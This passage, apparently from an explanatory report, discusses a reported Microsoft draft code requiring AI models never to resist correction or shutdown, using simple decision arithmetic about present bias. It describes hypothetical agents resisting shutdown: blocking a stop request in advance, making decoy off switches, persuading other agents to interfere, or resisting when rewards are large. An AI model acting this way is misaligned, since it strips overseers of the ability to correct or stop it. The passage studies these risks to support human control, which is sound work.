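In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that would require its AI models never to resist correction or shutdown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Microsoft invited six weeks of public feedback and planned to use the code in training after that. The draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

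Such a rule is meant to hold whatever the agent prefers at the time. The agent doesn't have to compare the 7 points from carrying on with the delayed benefit of stopping, so present bias shouldn't matter if it follows the rule.

The code would also have a model treat any violation as a failure. In the first worked case, carrying on would then be worth 0 instead of 7, so the agent would stop. This depends on the agent counting the violation as a failure when it decides. If it instead expects a penalty later, present bias weakens the deterrent. An immediate penalty would need to be more than 1 point to make the agent stop, but a later one would need to be more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7 points.

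The rule must also cover what the agent does long before anyone asks it to stop. In the second case, the agent has a reason at step 0 to block the request that comes at step 50. A rule that applied only at step 50 would have no effect, because the agent accepts the request at that point anyway.

Thornley doubts that training can reliably produce such a general rule. If an agent stops blocking access to its off switch after a developer penalises it for doing so, it might have learned to leave the switch alone entirely, or only to avoid the penalised methods. It might still make a decoy switch or persuade another agent to interfere. Its aversion to resisting shutdown could also be strong enough for every training situation but too weak when a much larger reward is at stake. A patient agent has more reason to look for such gaps, because it will give up more now to keep pursuing a distant goal.
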